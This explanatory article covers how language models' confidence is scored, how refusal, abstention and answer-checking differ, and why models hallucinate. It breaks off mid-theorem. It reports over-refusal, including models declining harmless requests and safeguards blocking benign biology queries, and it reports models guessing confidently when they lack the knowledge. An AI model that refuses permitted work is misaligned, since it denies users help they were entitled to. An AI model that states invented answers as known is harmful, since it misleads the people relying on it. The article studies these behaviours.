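# Scoring a language model's confidence in its own answers, and why checking is harder than refusing

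## Refusing, saying "I don't know" and checking an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle starts again. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model for which the text so far is a conversation and the continuation is the reply. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

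p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that every language model has token probabilities by construction, whereas any other sign of confidence has to come from prompting or interpretation. But they are easy to misread. A reply of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, before they compare long replies with short ones. The probability is also for a particular wording rather than for a fact, so "1.5 bar" and "one and a half bar" split the probability the model gives to that pressure.

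The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the corpus for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens. Then they train the model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and the developers adjust the model towards the kind they preferred. Where a program can mark the replies, for instance by running code against tests, automatic feedback replaces human judgement. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its success rate reasonably well after the first stage. Instruction tuning and RLHF make the match worse, even when they make the model more accurate.

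### Three questions about one boiler

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the pressure gauge on their home boiler has dropped to zero and asks how to repair it. The chatbot's developer has to consider whether the chatbot should answer at all, whether the model has enough information to answer, and whether its answer is right.

Whether to answer is a matter of policy. Topping up the water is harmless, but if the user then asks how to dismantle the gas valve, the developer may want the chatbot to decline and suggest a licensed engineer. This is refusal, which *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines as declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even when the model could comply. Whether the model should refuse doesn't depend on how much it knows about gas valves.

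The same paper uses "abstention" for what a model does when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The boiler may be a rare make that hardly appears in the training text, or the user may mention a fault code without naming the manufacturer. In the second case, more stored knowledge wouldn't help, and the model should ask who made the boiler. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including underspecified questions, questions with false premises and questions whose answers have gone out of date. They tested 20 leading models and found that larger models did little better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average.

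Now suppose the chatbot does answer, and tells the user to open the filling loop until the gauge reads 1.5 bar, then close it. Verifying the answer means finding out whether it is right for this boiler. The instruction would read just as fluently if it belonged to a different model with a different valve, so its wording and tone don't show whether it is correct. The user could check the manufacturer's manual, or follow the instruction and look at the gauge the next morning.

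Checking is harder than refusing because the chatbot may lack the information it needs. To decide whether to refuse, it needs the request and the policy, and it has both before it starts writing. A developer can also prepare thousands of example requests to decline. To decide whether to say "I don't know", the chatbot needs some estimate of what it has and hasn't learned. To check an answer about a boiler, it needs a fact that may appear nowhere in the conversation or the training text. A chatbot could therefore decline every question about gas valves, as its developer wanted, and still invent the procedure for filling the boiler.

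The research literature does not keep these terms separate. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to provide an answer and includes cases that depend on human values. OpenAI's published behaviour policy comes closer to the distinction drawn here. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the policy as covering risky situations and, separately, defaults for honesty and factuality.

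Even a plain "I don't know" can mislead. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 784 factual questions. The model declined 147 of them for lack of knowledge, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly every question about such events named a year. On obscure older facts, the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never declined. A cue in the question seems to have triggered the "I don't know", rather than any measure of the model's own ignorance.

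### Producing a number and marking it

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that an answer is correct. It can express finer degrees of certainty than a choice between answering and declining. "Scoring confidence" can mean either producing this number or grading it by comparing it with whether the answer turned out to be correct.

A developer can compute a model's confidence from token probabilities, or ask the model to write down a percentage, which is its stated confidence. Users, like the one with the boiler, see only the text, and they also infer confidence from behaviour such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating these measures as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it badly, or the reverse.

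Marking needs a confidence score and an outcome label for each answer. The label records whether the answer was right, and it must come from outside the model. Most question-answering, mathematics and coding benchmarks already supply it. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did include some. Free-form advice is harder to label than a benchmark answer, because a repair procedure with five correct steps and one wrong one has no obvious label.

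### Ten answers, marked three ways

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about home repairs. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five. Three answers in each group are right.

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so 70% of the answers scored at 70% should be right. Here the 60% group is calibrated and the 90% group is overconfident by 30 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes these gaps in one number. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Each group here has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

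The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. With three right and two wrong answers at each confidence level, the total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, and the mean over the ten answers is 0.285.

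Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer scores higher in six pairs, lower in six and the same in twelve, AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, which is no better than chance.

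If the chatbot instead states 60% confidence in all ten answers, ECE falls to 0, because six of the ten are right. The Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC is still 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. The score is now perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a user find the four wrong answers.

Two more invented scorers show what else can happen with six right answers out of ten.

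| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers (three right), 60% for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% for the six right answers, 20% for the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The scorer that gives right answers 30% and wrong answers 20% separates them perfectly but has the worst Brier score of the scorers compared. Its numbers are far off as probabilities, but someone with enough outcome labels could correct them by reading 30% as "right" and 20% as "wrong". Such relabelling doesn't change AUROC as long as the order stays the same.

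The Brier score depends on both properties, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of right answers and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 throughout the table. Miscalibration raises the score. Half of the original ten answers have a gap of 0.3, which adds 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 and brings the score to 0.285. Resolution is the extent to which different scores pick out groups with different success rates, and it lowers the Brier score. For the scorer with 80% and 40%, it subtracts 0.04 because each group's success rate is 20 points from the overall rate of 60%.

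Some real scorers behave very much like the uninformative constant scorer. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) took token-based scores from Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the TriviaQA dataset and corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities. ECE was 0.013, close to perfect, but AUROC was 0.495. The Brier score was 0.249, and stating 50% for every question gives 0.25 whatever the outcomes. They judged correctness by a threshold on word overlap with a reference answer. This is a rough method, so the third decimal isn't very reliable, but the contrast between ECE and AUROC is too wide for that to explain.

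A model that abstains when its confidence is low also withholds many correct answers, unless its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones very well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71, and let it abstain when its confidence was low. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. These percentages come from a simulation and would change with the distribution of the confidence scores.

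Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a model can inflate all its scores without changing its AUROC. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination ahead of calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) calls for both and describes a tension between them. Much of the disagreement seems to be about who will use the scores. Someone deciding whether a 70% chance of a correct repair is worth the risk of a flooded kitchen needs that probability to be accurate. A company that can have an engineer review one answer in ten needs scores that rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

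Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that five answers at 90% and five at 30% contain three right answers each. With two bins, ECE is 0.30. With one bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 60%, so ECE is 0. Small samples also add noise. Even if a scorer's 90% is perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five such answers will be right about one time in twelve, so the ten home-repair answers illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to show that a scorer is miscalibrated.

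### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to adjust their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system was in use. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a score that would give them no reason to do it.

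The argument takes a few lines. Say that the chatbot's best estimate of the chance that its boiler answer is right is p, and that it states q. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is zero at q = p, and because the second derivative is positive, the point is a minimum. The expected penalty can also be written as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The chatbot's choice of q affects only the second term, so stating anything other than p adds the square of the difference. When p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

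A scoring rule with this property is proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general definition in terms of rewards. Let S(P, Q) be the expected reward when a forecaster states the distribution P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches certainty.

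Many reasonable-looking rules fail to favor honest confidence. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and the outcome, rather than its square, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.6 that is 0.48 for an honest 60% and 0.40 for a false 100%, so the chatbot scores better by overstating its confidence. Gneiting and Raftery find a similar fault in the "linear score" for continuous quantities, which encourages forecasters to overstate the probability near the most likely values. Their zero-one score, which rewards a forecast whenever the outcome it rated most likely occurs, is proper but not strictly proper, because 60% and 99% get the same score. This difference matters when developers build training rewards from scoring rules.

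Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by stating their honest estimates, but those estimates may still be uninformative. In Brier's worked example, three of ten rain forecasts preceded rain, and the forecaster, who varied the probability from day to day, scored 0.19. Someone without any skill would have scored 0.42 at best, by stating 30% every time. (Brier added up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", so these figures are twice what today's version would give.) Brier also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 forecasts, and warned that even good agreement between them does not show how useful the forecasts are, since the most useful ones lie near 0 or 1.

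### A probability for one answer

A single answer isn't enough to check whether a model's 80% confidence was accurate, because the answer could be right or wrong and either result is compatible with 80%. A test needs many answers, and someone has to decide which ones to group together.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with life insurance. An insurer estimates the probability that a customer will die within a year by counting deaths among similar customers. No other customer is identical to her in every respect, so the insurer has to choose which characteristics to match. Matching on age and weight gives a different rate from matching on medical history.

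If the chatbot that states 60% confidence in all ten answers gets only the four boiler questions wrong, it is perfectly calibrated over home repairs in general. But it is right 0% of the time on boilers, and it is underconfident on everything else because it is right every time. All three descriptions are correct, and the question from the user with the dead gauge is both a home repair question and a boiler question.

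Measured results also depend on the questions, so a claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies which questions were used. Abbasli and colleagues used one method to score Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions. ECE was 0.046 on TriviaQA, 0.197 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 0.386 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.765 on TriviaQA to 0.408 on TruthfulQA, where a higher confidence score was, if anything, a sign of error.

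Comparing models by Brier score can also mislead when their questions differ in difficulty. A chatbot that is right on 95% of easy questions and states 95% each time scores 0.0475, which is better than the 0.20 of the scorer with 80% and 40% in the table, although only the latter separates its better answers from its worse ones. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

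Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise even when probability is treated as a degree of belief instead of a frequency (the subjectivist interpretation), and also under the classical, logical and propensity interpretations. Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about systems that make predictions in bulk. They call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group matches the average outcome to within a small tolerance, which an evaluator can test on many overlapping groups. If two models pass every test so far and still disagree on a sizeable share of cases, those cases form a new group, and outcomes there will show that at least one of the models is wrong. This works for populations, but Roth and Tolbert concede that it leaves the individual case open. It also needs groups large enough to count outcomes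 in, and a single fault on a single make of boiler may never occur often enough to form one.

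## How a model decides to decline

To train a model to refuse, a developer collects requests and labels each one acceptable or unacceptable under the policy. People then write the reply they want, perhaps a polite refusal to a question about dismantling the gas valve and an ordinary answer to one about topping up the water. Training raises the probability of the tokens in that reply. Preference training can follow, in which people compare a reply that declines with one that complies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with stricter and looser safeguards, mentions crowd workers who do preference selection and safety evaluation. After enough examples, the model's most probable opening to a request that resembles the unacceptable ones is a phrase that declines it.

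### Two ways to get refusal wrong

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which developers call over-refusal. Developers need to measure both error rates, because a model could avoid either error entirely by always refusing or always answering. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, refused 0.13% of the harmless ones.

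Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports a similar pattern. The model rarely over-refused, but it handled single harmful requests slightly less well than Claude Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. The trade-off was clearer in tests where the model carried out multi-step computer tasks as an agent. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had found the opposite shift in Claude Sonnet 5 a few months earlier. In security-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more.

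Some blocks come from safeguards separate from the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company tuned them conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms.

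Over-refusal rates also depend on how close the test questions are to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so a rate means little without a description of the questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts written by subject experts, ranging from benign questions to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. The model still refused more than four in ten, but the test deliberately includes harmless questions near the boundary.

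Neither error rate depends on whether the answer is right. If the chatbot invents a procedure for the filling loop, a refusal test counts that as a success, because the request was harmless and the chatbot answered it.

### Leaning towards an answer

Whether a model should abstain usually depends on what that model has learned, so nobody can label the request in advance. Questions that no one could answer from the information available are an exception. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* to study how a model internally chooses between answering and abstaining. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

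The researchers measured each model's leaning before it wrote its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Some tokens open phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". Nguyen and colleagues put these in an abstaining set A and all the others in an answering set C. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

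Δ(x) = (highest logit in C) − (highest logit in A)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so when Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write.

The ten models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Their margins separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models carried information about whether a question had an answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B, and wrongly declined about 32% of the answerable ones. Making these models more reluctant to answer in general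 would therefore reduce the first error but increase the second.

Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's components to find where the leaning comes from. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the result. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum with one term for each component. A positive term pushes the model towards answering, and a negative term pushes it towards abstaining.

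The researchers then gave every component a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1, and tuned the gates so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. In one run they added pressure to close all the gates, and in another they added pressure to open them all. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These labelled components, a median of 5.2% of the total, make up what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

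The components that push a model towards answering tend to be in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained or answered. When the model abstained, the margin then dropped sharply. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop after that was too small to reverse it.

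Amplifying the components gave further evidence that the late correction is weak. Multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by ten almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but multiplying the output of abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000 still left much wrongful answering.

One result fits this account less well. Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more, as expected, but so did removing the commitment-promoting ones. Removing the latter flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that the commitment-promoting components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, and that models largely lose this distinction without them. That seems right, and it means the labels are a little misleading. The gating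 method sorts components by how their contributions differ between the two kinds of question, so a "commitment-promoting" component needn't always push the model towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether to abstain based on the circuit's contributions. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. Training on labelled examples alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same kind of network averaged only about 69%, no better than the margin, when it used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. However, HaMI, an existing detector that uses much more of a model's internal activity, reached about 79%. The network also beat the margin by 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, and the gain held for two larger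 models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues studied unanswerable questions, but not wrong answers to answerable ones. Such a network might detect that a user gave a fault code without naming the boiler's manufacturer, but it can't check whether 1.5 bar is the right pressure.

### Recognising a name

Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work on a related failure, in which a model recognises a name and wrongly treats the question as one it can answer. Anthropic's interpretability researchers described this in 2025 after tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that some features (patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable idea) were active by default when a user asked a question and pushed the model towards saying it couldn't answer. Features for well-known people and things suppressed that default. The model therefore said basketball when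 the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. They could make it reply that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the features that suppress the default.

The false answers arise because recognising a name takes less knowledge than answering a question about it. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. The name was familiar enough to turn off the "I can't answer" response, but the model didn't have the correct answer to give instead. A chatbot could make the same mistake about a popular make of boiler if its training data included the brand name thousands of times but not the service manual.

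In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention was the default and recognition overrode it, whereas in the ten smaller models commitment built up first and abstention came late. Both accounts could be true, because the models and questions differed. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions came with a passage to read, where recognising a name would help little. The Anthropic account also rests on a close reading of a few prompts in one model, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how many false answers it explains.

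### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

If familiar names can switch abstention off, surface cues might explain most abstentions. Kazei's small model offers some evidence for this, since it declined only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared such cues with the model's own confidence as explanations for abstention. They first asked GPT-4o to answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options each. They computed its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

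Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second round far better than the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or the availability of relevant documents. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt probably affected this threshold, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

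The threshold was also very soft, so GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when deciding whether to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, which means it gave up more than half of its correct answers. On the separate set of questions, its confidence had distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. A strict cut-off on a score that good would have removed far more of the errors.

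To test for cause and effect, the researchers needed access to a model's internal activity, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, subtracted the average for 25 questions where it favoured an answer only weakly, and added the difference to the model's activity on 500 new questions. This technique is called activation steering. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

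Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure deserves some caution because they derive "confidence in abstaining" from the probability of the token that selects abstention, the fifth option, and the model abstains when that token is the most probable. A measure that includes this probability will account for much of the change in abstention almost by definition. The steering direction has a similar weakness because the researchers built it from the gap between answering and abstaining, not from confidence in the answer alone. The first experiment avoids this problem because it measured confidence before abstention was an option, but it shows only a correlation.

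The correlation also appeared in larger models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend on a signal that is a poor guide to its errors.

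### Telling a model when to abstain

A developer might hope to set the threshold by instruction, for example by telling the chatbot to give a repair procedure only if it is at least 90% sure. Kumaran and colleagues tried this with thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not at the right places. If C is its confidence in percent, their fitted model puts the threshold at which it abstained half the time at roughly

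T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction, the threshold T would equal its confidence C. For 80% confidence the formula gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o declined about half of the questions on which it was 80% confident, even when the instruction required only 46%. Given the same instruction, Gemma almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%. The instruction used was the one that worked best out of 20 paraphrases.

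The same simple instruction can affect models very differently. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, on questions about mostly obscure facts. The share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave fell from 53% to 22%, but it kept only 47% of the answers it would have got right.

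Zong and colleagues had more success when they also asked for a confidence score, added some principles about honesty and told the model it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 0.7. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its correct answers. Of the parts they tested, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. For GPT-5 mini, though, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better at the same rate of answering.

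An announced payoff can change how often a model abstains without the model working out what the payoff implies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested for this with a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed because ordinary right-or-wrong grading never penalises a guess. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering, so it should answer exactly when p is greater than t. Moon gave this scoring rule to 12 versions of four open models, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and varied t.

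At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst model, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of p.

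Low confidence alone does not explain the flat 91% abstention rate. A model would be right to abstain at every threshold Moon used if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct. But when Moon asked the models in a fresh chat whether their answers were correct, and adjusted the resulting probabilities using known outcomes, 46% of the answers cleared the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of those were right. In another test, Moon showed a model its own answer, stated how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on their own answers still barely changed with t.

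These results may not carry over to the largest models. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A developer can also have ordinary software release an answer only when its adjusted probability exceeds t. Coverage, the share of questions answered, then can't rise as t increases. In Moon's tests at t = 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction, as long as the adjustment was fitted to outcomes from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the adjustment on general trivia from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the software released 29% of the answers at t = 0.75. So many were wrong that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

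## Why a model guesses, and why true examples cannot teach it to spot errors

A model may guess even when the user has asked it not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

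Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two causes. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, makes some false statements unavoidable. Later, developers grade their models with tests that reward guessing.

### Producing a statement and recognising a valid one

In their argument about training, Kalai and colleagues show that a model that rarely produced errors could also tell valid statements from invalid ones well. Where nothing in the training text would let a model tell them apart, it must therefore produce errors.

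Suppose a finite set of plausible statements is divided into valid statements V and errors E, and the training text contains only valid statements. This makes the model's task easier than it would be with real text, which also contains errors. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the training text and p̂(x) the probability that the trained model produces it. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

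Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. The model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid when p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as an error otherwise, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

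err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and T is the set of statements that the model rates above the threshold. The calibration term δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to T and T's probability in the training text, |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share m of the training text, this adds m/2 to err_iiv. The model gives all the statements the classifier rejects a total probability of at least m − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest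 falls on errors.

The bound can be very tight, as it is for a single unknown birthday, which has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen the date and spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and misclassifies the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

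If "I don't know" also counts as valid, a model can avoid all errors by always saying it. This is consistent with the bound because, if the training text always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on a reply the text never uses, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

However, the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero. Developers adjust the model to reduce the average of −log p̂(x), the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, over the training text. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements in T by a suitable constant, and rescaling the rest to match, would improve that score. A small δ is a much weaker property than a low ECE, since it concerns a single threshold. The model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates had a small δ even though it had no information about which date was correct.

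The bound therefore applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Later training can raise δ and remove errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

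### Facts that appear once

To use the bound, we need to know how many questions the model has had no chance to learn. Birthdays are a convenient case because no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of unlearnt questions with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the fraction of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

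Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model names a date for these people about as often as the source would. Its guesses are right one time in 365, so it should be wrong on about 20% of birthday questions.

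The exact theorem has some correction terms. Write sr for the singleton rate (the 20%), N for the number of training examples and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c. With a probability of at least 99%,

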